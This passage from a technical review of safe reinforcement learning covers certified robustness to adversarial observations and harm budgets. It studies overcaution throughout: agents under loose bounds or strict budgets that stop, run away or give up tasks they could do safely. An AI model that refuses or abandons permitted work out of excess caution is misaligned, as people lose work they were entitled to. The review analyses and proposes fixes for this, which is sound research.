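With exact bounds, the robot compares 2 with 0 and goes ahead. Going ahead is always the right choice, because its worst result is better than the best result of stopping. With the loose bounds, the robot compares −5 with 0 and stops, which gives up at least 1 point of value and possibly 9.

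The lower bound for going ahead could be almost 2 points too low without changing the decision. An error of 7 points would also leave the decision unchanged if the bound for stopping were 7 points too low as well, since the robot would then compare −5 with −7. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) shows that CARRL makes the same choice as the exact rule whenever the loose bounds keep the actions in the same order. The decision can go wrong when the bounds are loose for useful actions but tight for the null action. This may well be common, because the value of standing still often depends less on exactly where everybody is.

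CARRL also provides a certificate, which is an upper bound on how much value the agent can lose compared with the best action for the true situation. It equals the highest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of the chosen action. When the robot in the example stops, the certificate is 10 − 0 = 10. When it goes ahead with exact bounds, the certificate is still 9 − 2 = 7, although the robot loses nothing. Both certificates are sound, but the designers can't determine from either one whether the robot chose well.

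### Why the agent ran away

Everett and colleagues tested CARRL on a simulated vehicle that had to pass one other moving agent. The vehicle travelled at a constant 1 m/s and chose among 11 changes of heading. Its reward was 1 for reaching its goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 if it did neither. An attacker or random noise shifted the observed position of the other agent.

Under attacks of up to 0.23 m, raising CARRL's radius from zero to about 0.1 m reduced collisions and increased the reward. Lütjens and colleagues found that the same change lowered the reward very little when the observations were correct. However, the reward began to drop sharply somewhere between 0.1 m and 0.2 m. At a radius of 2 m, the vehicle steered away from the other agent and never reached its goal, even with perfect observations. Because the vehicle could not stop, steering away was its null action, which earned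 nothing but was better than a collision.

The bounds become looser as the radius grows. If the input to a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, CARRL's lower bound on the output falls to −0.5, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. For an input between −2 and 2, the bound falls to −1. The errors then pass through the rest of the network. In one example with a large radius, the lowest value the researchers found for an action was 0.3, while the bound was 0.16.

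Looseness seems to have mattered little at the radii where CARRL was useful. Everett and colleagues repeated the test with a tighter but slower bound. Below a radius of 0.1, the two versions chose the same action in more than 99% of time steps. CARRL did slightly better than the tighter version when the radius was too small for the attack and slightly worse when it was too large, so its looseness acted like a small increase in the radius. The tighter bound was also inexact, so the comparison doesn't measure the full effect of looseness.

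In a test on the video game Pong, an attacker shifted the image of the ball down by up to 7 pixels. The agent tried every position the ball could really have, so its worst-case calculation was exact. Over 50 games per setting, the reward rose until the agent's radius (the largest shift it guarded against) roughly matched the attacker's, then fell. The overcaution at larger radii therefore came from guarding against larger shifts than the attacker made, not from a loose bound.

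Lütjens and colleagues suggest another cause for the vehicle's behaviour. A large radius includes situations that were rare in the network's training, so its values for those situations may be wrong. They add that even with perfect values, an agent might run away or stop if every action could lead to a collision, as in the freezing robot problem.

Loose network bounds can still be better than a simpler margin, such as treating the other agent as large enough to fill the whole region where it might be. In the cases that Everett and colleagues plotted, this margin gave every action a lower value than CARRL's bounds did.

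### Pessimism that spreads through training

CARRL leaves the trained network unchanged. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, use bounds during training instead. Their method, WocaR-RL, teaches a second network the worst-case value W of each action, assuming that an attacker alters every later observation by up to ε. When an action earns reward r and leads to a new state s′, the learning target for W is

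r + γ × [ min over a′ in A(s′): W(s′, a′) ]

Here γ is the discount factor, and A(s′) is the set of actions that the attacker could trick the agent into taking in s′.

Finding this set exactly is too hard, so the method computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. In the version for video games, IBP gives each action's score an interval. The larger set includes an action if the top of its interval is above the bottom of every other action's interval. Looser bounds widen the intervals, which can add actions to the set but never remove any. Since the target is a minimum over this set, looser bounds can lower it or leave it unchanged.

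Suppose a robot is about to pass some stairs. The loose intervals in the table are 2 points too wide at each end.

| Action near the stairs | Exact score | Loose score | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 5 to 7 | 3 to 9 | 8 |
| Slow down | 4 to 6 | 2 to 8 | 6 |
| Turn towards the stairs | 1 to 3 | −1 to 5 | −10 |

With exact scores, no attack within the radius can make the robot turn towards the stairs, because that action scores at most 3 and continuing scores at least 5. The worst action in the set is slowing down. If the step towards the stairs earns 1 and γ is 0.9, its target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. With the loose scores, turning could score as high as 5 and continuing as low as 3, so the set also includes turning and the target becomes 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.

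The error then spreads to earlier steps. If each earlier step also earns 1 and leads only to the next step, the target one step earlier is 6.8 with exact scores and −6.2 with loose ones. Two steps earlier, the targets are 7.1 and −4.6. The robot may learn to avoid the whole corridor because of a turn that no attacker could have caused.

Each step multiplies the gap by γ, but errors from different steps add up. If looseness lowers every target by a further δ, the total error approaches δ / (1 − γ), which is 10δ when γ is 0.9 and 100δ when γ is 0.99.

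### Putting the caution where mistakes are costly

A large set of possible actions does little harm if all of them have similar values. WocaR-RL therefore gives each state an importance weight:

w(s) = highest action value in s − lowest action value in s

If the ordinary values near the stairs are 8, 6 and −10, the weight is 18. In an open hall where every action is worth between 7 and 8, the weight is 1. During training, the method penalizes the policy for reacting to small changes in the observation and multiplies the penalty by this weight, so the same reaction is penalized 18 times as heavily near the stairs as in the hall. This should keep the dangerous action out of the set near the stairs, while leaving the agent freer to respond to what it observes in the hall. In Pong, Liang and colleagues found high weights when the ball was close to the agent's paddle.

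The method also limits pessimism by mixing the worst-case values with ordinary ones. In the video games, the worst-case values had no weight for the first 2 million training steps and the same weight as the ordinary values by the end.

Neither measure tightens the bounding method, and Liang and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds could improve their results. They also trained simulated robots, but give two different accounts of how they computed the bounds, one using a tighter relative of IBP and the other using PGD, the search used in adversarial training. A search can miss actions that an attacker could cause, so PGD would not give a sound bound. The robot results are therefore weaker evidence about looseness than the game results.

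### Rewards with and without an attack

The table shows average rewards in four Atari games, with the attack radius given as a share of the full brightness range. The attacker, PA-AD, is learned and was the strongest in the study.

| Game | Training | No attack | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Ordinary | 21.0 | −18.2 | −19.0 |
| Pong | WocaR-RL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.7 |
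| Freeway | Ordinary | 34.0 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| Freeway | WocaR-RL | 31.2 | 24.9 | 12.3 |
| BankHeist | Ordinary | 1,308 | 213 | 102 |
| BankHeist | WocaR-RL | 1,220 | 1,096 | 754 |
| RoadRunner | Ordinary | 45,527 | 842 | 203 |
| RoadRunner | WocaR-RL | 44,156 | 38,954 | 8,239 |

Training with WocaR-RL reduced the reward without an attack by at most 8%. Under attacks of radius 1/255, the agents kept at least about 80% of their no-attack reward, so this looks like useful caution. At 3/255, they kept 94% in Pong but only 19% in RoadRunner. The table has only one no-attack figure for each agent, so it doesn't show how much reward agents would lose if they were trained for a larger radius.

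For the simulated robots, Liang and colleagues report results for one radius per task. They compare WocaR-RL with SA-PPO, an earlier method that penalizes changes of action equally in every state. Each cell gives the reward without an attack, then under PA-AD.

| Robot and radius | Ordinary | SA-PPO | WocaR-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 / −356 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 6,032 / 4,269 |
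| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 / 160 | 3,705 / 856 | 3,616 / 2,579 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 / 804 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 4,156 / 2,722 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 / −2,580 | 4,292 / −1,296 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO, which applies equal caution everywhere, lost 49% of the ordinary reward, while WocaR-RL lost 15% and earned far more under attack. The importance weights explain only part of this difference, because SA-PPO also lacks the worst-case values. On Hopper and Walker2d, SA-PPO lost no reward without an attack, so uniform caution doesn't always reduce ordinary reward.

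In theory, an agent may be able to become robust to small changes without performing worse when there is no attack. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under attack, assuming that a change within the radius never alters which action is best. They argue that ordinary agents are fragile because training reduces the average error in their value estimates, which can leave large errors in tiny regions that an attacker can find.

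The assumption is plausible for a brightness change of 3/255, which hardly hides the ball in Pong. It fails if a pedestrian may be 2 m from where they appear to be, because the best action then depends on where they really are. Lost reward at a small radius therefore suggests faulty training or loose bounds, but some loss at a large radius may be unavoidable.

### When risk aversion goes too far

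A designer can also make an agent cautious by training it to dislike uncertain rewards. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, examined how this affects the reward that they could guarantee under attack. They trained agents to maximize

(1/β) ln E[exp(βX)] ≈ average of X + (β/2) × variance of X

where X is the total reward and the approximation holds for β near zero. A negative β makes the agent risk-averse. For example, a gamble that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability has an average of 5, but at β = −0.2 it scores only 2.8. The agent would prefer a certain reward of 4.

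To certify an agent, the researchers add random noise to its observations. A small attack then only slightly changes the distribution of what the agent observes. If the attack changes the observation by at most ε in total and the noise has standard deviation σ, the two distributions differ by no more than

2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When ε equals σ, this is 38%. The certificate allows for the attack moving up to 38% of the probability from the best runs to the worst. For the gamble, this lowers the guaranteed average from 5 to about 1.2, while the certain reward stays at 4. The researchers subtract a further margin because they estimate the rewards from a limited number of runs, and the result holds with 99% confidence.

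This bound can be very loose, because a small change to an observation may not turn the best run into the worst. It favours agents whose rewards vary little, whatever causes the variation. That probably explains part of the benefit of risk-averse training, especially against larger attacks. The certificate also covers only a change to the first observation, while CARRL and WocaR-RL allow for changes at every step.

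The researchers tested agents on landing a spacecraft, balancing a pole and maintaining a machine. Risk-averse training generally gave higher certified bounds than ordinary training, especially for large attacks. In the landing task, the bound improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The same rise and fall appeared in the other two tasks, whether the certificate covered the plain average or a risk-averse score. The fall is visible at only one or two settings, but it is less likely to be due to chance because it appears in all three tasks.

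The machine task suggests why risk-averse training can help an agent cope with false readings. The machine's wear runs from 0 to 10. Maintenance costs 2, or 5 once wear has reached 9, and doing nothing costs nothing. The best policy is to maintain the machine when its wear reaches some threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. Suppose the true wear is 8 but a false reading shows 6. An agent with a threshold of 7 does nothing, while one with a threshold of 5 correctly maintains the machine despite the error.

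If the threshold is too low, the agent performs maintenance that the machine doesn't need. In the extreme case, it would repair the machine at every step and ignore its sensor, so false readings couldn't affect it. Each repair would also reduce its reward by at least 2. Its guaranteed reward would be close to its actual reward, but both would be poor.

### Other kinds of change

All these methods assume that the observation may be wrong but that the world works as it did in training. Everett and colleagues also tested CARRL when the other agent's behaviour changed. The vehicle had trained with agents that cooperated or at least did not seek a collision. In the test, the vehicle's observations were correct, but the other agent sometimes aimed straight at the vehicle's predicted position.

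A larger radius reduced collisions here too. Some caution increased the reward against every hostile agent, and the best radius tended to be larger when the agent was more hostile. The gain in reward was smaller than with false observations, and too large a radius again made the vehicle overcautious. When the other agent cooperated, CARRL had little effect.

The caution carried over because a vehicle that keeps its distance when it is unsure where the other agent is also has room to escape a pursuer. There is less reason to expect such a benefit if the vehicle's steering weakens or the road becomes slippery, because the radius covered only the other agent's position, not errors in how the vehicle itself would move. Everett and colleagues leave certified protection against changed physics, such as disturbance forces, as an open question.

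WocaR-RL's simulated walker learned to lower its body, while a walker trained against a learned attacker hopped on one leg. The lower, more cautious posture might also help against a push or an uneven floor, but the attacks Liang and colleagues used changed only what the robots observed.

Protection against small changes to each pixel may not extend to other changes in the image. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that adversarially trained game-playing agents, including some with "certified robust" training, coped worse than ordinary ones with natural changes to their observations that people would hardly notice. This held across a wide range of settings. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites this finding and examines such changes in Pong, including rotation, blur, a shifted perspective and compression.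 The pattern resembles the certified classifiers' trouble with brightness, because a slight rotation can change many pixels by more than the radius allows even though the best move stays the same.

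## Reinforcement learning agents that give up when the harm budget shrinks

An agent can also become too pessimistic without a computed bound. In the corridor with the stairs, loose intervals lowered the agent's values for every earlier step. A few bad accidents early in training can have much the same effect, and so can a harm budget that leaves no room for mistakes while the agent is still learning.

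The cases in this section involve strict harm budgets and overestimated risk. The agents estimate rewards and costs from experience, and no theorem guarantees that the true risk stays below the estimate, as a formal bound would. An agent may still behave as it would under a very loose bound, staying near the start, stopping moving or never attempting the task.

### Two ways to enforce a budget

Lagrangian methods turn the budget into a price for harm. They train the agent to maximize

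J(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

where J(π) is the expected reward of policy π, C(π) its expected cost and d the budget. The price λ is the Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the method updates it:

new λ = old λ + α (C(π) − d)

Here α sets the size of the step, and λ never goes below zero. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that this makes the multiplier a running total of past violations. It therefore reacts late and tends to overshoot.

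Overshooting λ does more damage when the harm budget is zero. Suppose attempting a task earns a reward of 10 but causes 2 units of harm while the agent is still clumsy, and standing still earns no reward and causes no harm. Once λ is above 5, an attempt scores worse than standing still, so the agent stops trying. With a budget of 1, C(π) − d is then −1, and λ falls at every update until an attempt scores better than standing still. With a budget of 0, C(π) − d is 0 and λ doesn't change. The agent may never try again, even if practice would have reduced the harm to zero.

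In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) note that the multiplier can only rise under a zero budget, so the result depends heavily on its starting value. A bad starting value can leave the agent unsafe or overcautious, just as a badly tuned fixed penalty can.

At each update, constrained policy optimization (CPO) looks for the highest-reward policy that is close to the current one and within the harm budget. If no nearby policy is within the budget, CPO takes a recovery step, which reduces harm as much as possible regardless of the reward.

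Wagner and colleagues use a small example to show that recovery steps can permanently limit an agent's reward. Suppose an agent gets its reward by entering a room with two buttons, one harmless and one that sometimes causes harm. The best policy always enters and presses the harmless button. An untrained agent enters half the time and presses either button. It can cause less harm by avoiding the harmful button or by staying out of the room. CPO never makes entering more likely, because that would bring the agent to the harmful button more often. The agent therefore gets at most half the possible reward, although the best policy is perfectly safe.

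### When early accidents make everything look dangerous

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this overcaution to primacy bias, the lasting influence of an agent's earliest experiences. An untrained agent moves almost at random, so it has many accidents. If the penalties are heavy, the agent may come to overestimate the risk everywhere. It then explores less and collects little evidence that could correct the error.

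The researchers demonstrated this in Island Navigation, a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. Water brings a penalty and ends the episode, and only the goal brings a reward. They made four maps with different starts, goals and water so the agent couldn't memorize a single route. The agent was a DQN, a network that estimates the value of each action, here from a picture of the whole grid.

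The DQN gave all squares uniformly low values, whether or not they were near water. It moved back and forth between two or three squares close to the start until the episode ended after 100 steps. The game has no action for staying in place, so moving back and forth was about as close as the agent could get to a null action. It kept out of the water but didn't consistently reach the goal.

Mani and colleagues then added one number to the input, the distance to the nearest water. The agent now gave low values to squares next to water and high values to squares three steps away. It explored more of the map and learned the best policy. The rewards and penalties hadn't changed, so the first agent's caution was unnecessary. That agent had failed to learn how danger varied from square to square, even though the picture already showed where the water was.

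Resetting an agent during training is a known remedy for primacy bias, but here it barely improved performance and caused many more failures, because a reset agent has to learn about the water again, partly by falling in.

Strict budgets had a similar effect on CPO. In another task, a simulated hand has to turn a pen to a given angle without dropping it. Each episode can have at most one drop, which counts as 1 against the budget, so a budget of 0.1 allows a drop in one episode out of ten. As the researchers lowered the budget, CPO dropped the pen less often but also got worse at turning it. At 0.01, or one drop in a hundred episodes, it learned nothing about the task and ended up keeping the hand still. To avoid this, the researchers used a budget of 0.1 for their main tests.

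### Estimating the steps left before harm

Most tasks have no simple equivalent of the distance to water, so Mani and colleagues trained a second network to estimate one. Given a state, it predicts how many steps remain before harm occurs, as a probability for each group of four steps up to a horizon of 40 or 80. It learns from the agent's own recent episodes. If the agent hits an obstacle at step 50, the state at step 47 gets the label 3. If an episode ends without harm, all its states get the full horizon as their label. Training minimizes

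loss = −ln(probability the network gave to the correct label)

so the loss is 0.69 if the network gave the correct label a probability of 50%, and 2.3 if it gave it 10%.

The agent receives these probabilities as part of its input. The method doesn't block actions or change the budget or rewards, so the agent has to learn how to use the probabilities.

The table compares CPO with and without the estimate. In SafeMetaDrive, the agent drives a simulated car through traffic. PointGoal1 and PointButton1 are from Safety Gym, a standard set of navigation tasks. The agent has to reach a goal in the first and press the right button in the second, while avoiding hazards. Performance is the average return, except in SafeMetaDrive, where it is the share of successful trips. Harm is measured during training, as the number of drops for the pen, the total cost for SafeMetaDrive and the cost per 100 steps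 for the two Safety Gym tasks.

| Task | Performance, CPO | Performance, with estimate | Harm, CPO | Harm, with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| SafeMetaDrive | 0.088 | 0.47 | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| PointGoal1 | 6.25 | 11.63 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| PointButton1 | 0.91 | 2.21 | 1.64 | 1.53 |

With the same budget, the agent earned more reward and caused less harm in every task, so CPO's earlier caution was not necessary for safety. The results vary a lot between the five training runs, especially in SafeMetaDrive, where the 0.47 has a standard deviation of 0.34. But adding the estimate to each of three other algorithms also improved both measures in all four tasks, which is unlikely to be chance.

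In PointGoal1, CPO earned little reward and still exceeded its harm budget, so it was probably clumsy as well as cautious. The budget was 10 per episode, or about 1 per 100 steps, and CPO averaged 1.61 per 100 steps over its training. A better estimate of danger should help with both the clumsiness and the caution.

When the researchers replaced the estimate with the probability of harm under the current policy, performance didn't improve, because CPO already computes something similar. Predicting the number of steps from the current policy's episodes alone helped, but less than also using episodes from older policies. Older episodes cover places the agent no longer visits, which is where an overcautious agent most needs evidence.

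The gain was also larger when danger was harder to recognise. In PointGoal1, the estimate raised the return by about 80% when the agent used LiDAR, which measures distances directly. With colour camera images, the return more than tripled, from 2.54 to 8.13.

The estimate didn't remove the conflict between safety and performance. When Mani and colleagues made the safety requirements stricter, both failures and returns fell, with or without the estimate. They also warn that the estimate can miss distant dangers. An agent at the start of a long one-way track that ends in an accident is already in danger, but the estimate is reassuring because the accident is many steps away.

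### When caution does buy safety

Wagner and colleagues tested CPO with a budget of zero in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They compared it with their own method, SB-TRPO, which requires each update to achieve only 75% of the largest possible cost reduction. Suppose the current policy has a cost of 20 and the safest nearby policy has a cost of 16. CPO's recovery step aims for 16, while SB-TRPO only has to reach 17 and can use the remaining freedom to increase the reward. In the room example, this lets the agent learn to avoid the harmful button without also learning to stay outside. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealized version of SB-TRPO still reaches the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost.

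In the table, a harmless episode is one with no violation at all.

| Task | Reward, CPO | Reward, SB-TRPO | Harmless episodes, CPO | Harmless episodes, SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.96 | 7.5 | 99% | 99% |
| Swimmer Velocity | −3.8 | 49 | 99% | 98% |
| Hopper Velocity | 880 | 860 | 100% | 100% |
| Point Goal | −1.5 | 2.4 | 86% | 68% |
| Car Push | −1.4 | 0.53 | 93% | 71% |

In Car Circle and Swimmer Velocity, CPO lost most or all of its reward for almost no extra safety, which is clearly degenerate. In Hopper Velocity, its reward didn't collapse, so a zero budget doesn't always make an agent give up.

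The results on the last two tasks are less clear. In Point Goal, where an agent loses reward by moving away from the goal, CPO's reward was negative, so it would have scored higher by standing still. But it caused harm in 14% of episodes, compared with 32% for SB-TRPO, so some of its caution did make it safer. If the harm is a collision with a person, neither agent is fit for use, and finding a better method or adding safeguards matters more than choosing between them.

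The direction of CPO's updates helps explain its low rewards. In Car Circle, Wagner and colleagues found that most updates were at right angles to the direction that would have increased the reward, or pointed away from it. This suggests that CPO spent much of its training on recovery steps.

How much of its budget an agent uses can also help explain low rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports a test with a budget of 20 for every task. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to the standard learning algorithm PPO, earned a reward of 23.50 in Goal but only 1.81 in Push and 2.62 in Button. It had not frozen in Push and Button, because it used 19.82 and 18.50 of its budget there. The budget was probably too strict for tasks this hard, at least given the agent's skill.

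Another method in the same test, RLSF, had to infer the costs instead of receiving them. It earned only 5.78 in Goal, with a cost of 8.20, so it left more than half of its budget unused. It seems to have overestimated the risk. A larger budget might help in Push, but it would probably do little for an agent that doesn't use the budget it already has.

### Moving the estimate to another task

If the steps-to-harm estimate describes the surroundings and not just one task, it should remain useful when the task changes. Mani and colleagues trained it in PointButton1 and then used it in PointGoal1. The two tasks contain different objects, so the researchers first converted the LiDAR readings to a common format that gives the distance and type of the nearest object in each direction.

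In one test, the agent kept the estimate but learned a new policy from scratch. With the estimate frozen (not trained further), the agent learned faster than plain CPO and met its budget sooner. Its final return was lower than that of an agent that trained its estimate entirely in PointGoal1, because hazards are distributed differently in the two tasks. With the old estimate fine-tuned (trained further in the new task), the agent reached about the same final return as the one that trained its estimate entirely in PointGoal1, and met its budget sooner.

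In another test, the agent also kept its old policy. It again learned faster with the frozen estimate than with the transferred policy alone. Fine-tuning the estimate made learning faster still and improved compliance with the budget. The frozen estimate also remained useful when the researchers changed the budget in the new task. This makes sense, since the number of steps to a hazard doesn't depend on how many violations the designers allow.

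An agent can therefore carry some knowledge of danger into a new task without being equally cautious everywhere. But both tasks use the same robot and similar hazards, so the change is much milder than giving an insulin controller a new patient. The frozen estimate still ended with a lower return, which shows that old knowledge of danger can be slightly wrong even after a mild change.

### Doom with a budget of zero

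*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) tested strict budgets in six tasks built with the video game Doom, where the agent has only a first-person view. In Armament Burden, it collects weapons and delivers them without carrying too much. In Remedy Rush, it collects health items and avoids harmful ones. In Precipice Plunge, it climbs down a cave without hurting itself in a fall.

For the zero-budget tests, the researchers also changed the game's rules so that a violation either ended the episode or had another severe consequence, such as the loss of all the weapons the agent was carrying. Comparing these tests with the ordinary game therefore wouldn't separate the effect of the budget from that of the harsher rules.

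The table compares three agents under these strict rules at the easiest level. Plain PPO ignores costs, PPOCost subtracts them from the reward at a fixed rate of 1, and PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the rate during training. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost.

| Task | PPO | PPOCost | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 13.97 / 0.70 | 5.19 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| Volcanic Venture | 15.47 / 1,410 | 0.65 / 15.83 | 1.15 / 12.49 |
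| Remedy Rush | 18.09 / 8.28 | 0.01 / 0.21 | 0.01 / 0.19 |
| Collateral Damage | 10.12 / 9.40 | 0.47 / 0.55 | 0.15 / 0.54 |
| Precipice Plunge | 38.40 / 10.00 | 37.00 / 10.00 | 194.4 / 0.65 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 3.73 / 12.52 | 0.67 / 0.87 | 0.03 / 0.13 |

PPO-Lagrangian lost almost all reward in every task except Precipice Plunge. The loss was most clearly wasteful in Armament Burden, where exceeding the weight limit has a cost of 10. PPOCost earned a reward of 5.19 there with an average cost of 0.03, or about one violation in 330 episodes. PPO-Lagrangian eliminated these rare violations by giving up almost all of the reward.

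Plain PPO also did well in Armament Burden, although it received no cost signal. It learned to leave heavy weapons behind because overloading made it lose everything it carried. In this task, agents learned more useful caution from the consequences within the game than from the budget.

### Why the agent learned to climb down

Tomilin and colleagues don't explain why Precipice Plunge escaped the collapse, but the game's rules suggest a reason. At the easiest level, the agent descends a staircase with steps 24 units high. It earns 0.05 for every unit it descends, or 1.2 per step, and only falls of more than 96 units do damage. Even an untrained agent that stumbles down a few steps therefore gets a reward and no penalty.

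The other two agents jumped. A reward of 37 corresponds to a drop of 740 units, after which the episode ended with a cost of 10. For PPOCost, the jump was still worth 37 − 10 = 27. PPO-Lagrangian kept raising the weight on the cost as long as the agent got hurt, and at any weight above 3.7 the jump scored below zero. Walking down a step still earned 1.2, so the agent had a better option than standing still.

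In most of the other tasks, the agent's first attempts are dangerous. Remedy Rush starts with 40 harmful items and only 30 of the most common health item, scattered at random, so a wandering agent will soon pick up something harmful. In Volcanic Venture, lava covers 60% of the floor. As the penalty for harm rises, doing nothing starts to score better than anything else the agent has tried.

PPO-Lagrangian wasn't perfect in Precipice Plunge either. The researchers describe a descent without a single fall, but if every harmful fall has a cost of 10, the average cost of 0.65 suggests that about one episode in 15 ended in a harmful fall.

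A fixed penalty can cause the same collapse, as a separate test under the ordinary rules shows. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOCost with four penalty scales, which multiply the cost before it is subtracted from the reward. The first three columns of the table give their results for Remedy Rush. The last column, calculated from those results, gives the score each agent would get if the scale were 2.

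| Penalty scale in training | Reward | Cost | Reward − 2 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.94 | 50.49 | −6.04 |
| 0.5 | 57.04 | 23.06 | 10.92 |
| 1.0 | 18.30 | 6.03 | 6.24 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.06 |

The agent trained at a scale of 2 earned nothing. Measured by its own heavily penalized objective, it did worse than the agents trained at 0.5 and 1.0. Training settled on a policy that scored about zero, although one scoring almost 11 was possible. These sums ignore discounting, which could change them somewhat, but they suggest that the agent got stuck and that giving up was not its best option.

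In Precipice Plunge, the same increase from 1.0 to 2.0 barely changed the reward, which went from 196.93 to 203.46. This fits the explanation that a heavy penalty hardly lowers the reward when the agent can easily find safe ways to earn it.

An agent with a positive harm budget can recover from a cautious phase. The researchers mapped where an agent went in Remedy Rush as it trained with the ordinary budget, using PPOPID, a Lagrangian method with a more responsive penalty for harm. The agent first explored at random, then collected items recklessly, then hardly moved, and finally learned to collect many items within its budget. With a budget of zero, the penalty would not have fallen during the third phase, and the agent might have remained nearly still.

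### Tightening the budget gradually

Tomilin and colleagues suggest starting with a generous budget and reducing it to zero as the agent improves, but they did not test this. They did test keeping the budget fixed and starting with easier versions of the task, so that the agent learned the skill before facing the full danger. This increased the reward. In the hardest level of Remedy Rush, PPOPID earned a reward of 6.65 when it trained only there and 18.82 when it spent the same total time moving up through the three levels, though its cost also rose from 3.89 to 4.90. In Collateral Damage, the reward rose from 11.46 to 15.32 with almost no change in cost.

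*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) provides the most direct test of a shrinking budget. The agent gets its reward only if the cost of the whole run stays within the current budget. Before each round of training, the method uses recent runs to choose the smallest budget, no lower than the final one, at which the agent would have averaged a reward of at least 0.5. If no budget gives an average of 0.5, the method chooses the one with the highest average. The budget therefore tightens only as fast as the agent improves.

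A binary tree shows why it helps to start with a looser budget and tighten it. At each of H levels, the agent goes left or right, and only the path that always goes left has a cost of zero. With 12 levels, there are 4,096 paths, so an untrained agent with a zero budget succeeds about once in 4,096 runs and learns almost nothing in between. If the budget at first allows any path in the left half of the tree, the agent learns to start by going left. It learns the second turn when the budget is tightened, and so on. Tzannetos and colleagues prove that the number of runs required grows in proportion to H³ with their method and 2^H with a zero budget from the start. Going from 12 levels to 24 therefore multiplies the number of runs by 8 with their method and by 4,096 with a zero budget.

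They also tested the method in grid worlds where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava. Over 10 training runs, it did better than training with a zero budget from the start, with no budget, or with a random budget in each episode. This is good evidence that gradually tightening the budget to exactly zero can work, at least in small worlds.

The method also worked for a limit unrelated to harm. The researchers trained a small language model to solve arithmetic problems within a strict limit on the length of its answers. When they tightened the limit gradually, the model gave correct answers within the strict limit 74% of the time, compared with 61% when the strict limit applied from the start. A model trained with no limit solved 91% of the problems but never within the limit.

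These experiments don't fully settle the question for the Doom agents, which failed for a different reason. Under a strict budget, the agents of Tzannetos and colleagues rarely got a reward, but they didn't face heavy penalties. The Doom agents rarely got a reward and were heavily penalized as well. A generous early budget should also reduce the penalties, but nobody in these studies tried it on an agent that had already learned to avoid everything.

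The speed of tightening matters as well. Zhang and colleagues let the budget start at the agent's current cost and approach the final limit smoothly. If the cost is not changing at the start, their schedule is

budget at time t = d + (c₀ − d)(1 + kt) e^(−kt)

where c₀ is the starting cost, d the final limit and k the speed. With a starting cost of 60 and a limit of 25, the budget is about 51 when kt is 1, 32 when it is 3 and 26 when it is 5.

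In a task with a simulated racing car, the agent broke its limit in 33.1% of training when a schedule tightened the limit gradually, and in 65.4% without the schedule. Raising the tightening speed k from 0.1 to 0.25 increased the figure to 62.8%, which removed nearly all the benefit. These results show that gradual tightening can make training safer. They don't show that it helps an agent that has given up to recover, because the final limit was above zero and the researchers measured violations, not overcaution.

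A fixed schedule also has to suit the task. Tzannetos and colleagues found that an exponentially decaying schedule worked well when every task had the same final budget, but was less consistent when the budgets differed. Their method avoids this by setting each task's budget according to the agent's performance.

Another approach keeps the budget fixed and changes the shape of the penalty. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a small bonus for staying below its budget. If x is the estimated cost minus the budget, the penalty is

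x, if x is zero or more

α (exp(x/α) − 1), if x is below zero

With α at 0.5, the bonus is 0.32 when the cost is 0.5 below the budget and 0.49 when it is 2 below, and it never exceeds 0.5, so an agent that is already cautious gains very little by becoming even more cautious. If the bonus kept growing, it could outweigh the reward for the task, and the agent might give up the task to collect it.

Hazra and colleagues report good rewards and few violations, mostly with a budget of 25. The method helps much less at a budget of zero, because the true cost can't be below the budget. Unless the estimate is wrong, x is then never negative, so the bonus disappears and an ordinary penalty remains.

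Designers could also accept a larger final budget, but this doesn't reliably restore the lost reward. When Wagner and colleagues raised the budget of the existing methods from 0 to 15, the agents became much less safe in the easier tasks without earning much more. In the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly and safety clearly fell. Gradual tightening does end with the strict budget in force, but it permits violations during training. That is acceptable in a simulator, where violations hurt nobody, but much harder to justify for a robot learning among people.

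## An agent that learns to ask for help with unfamiliar images

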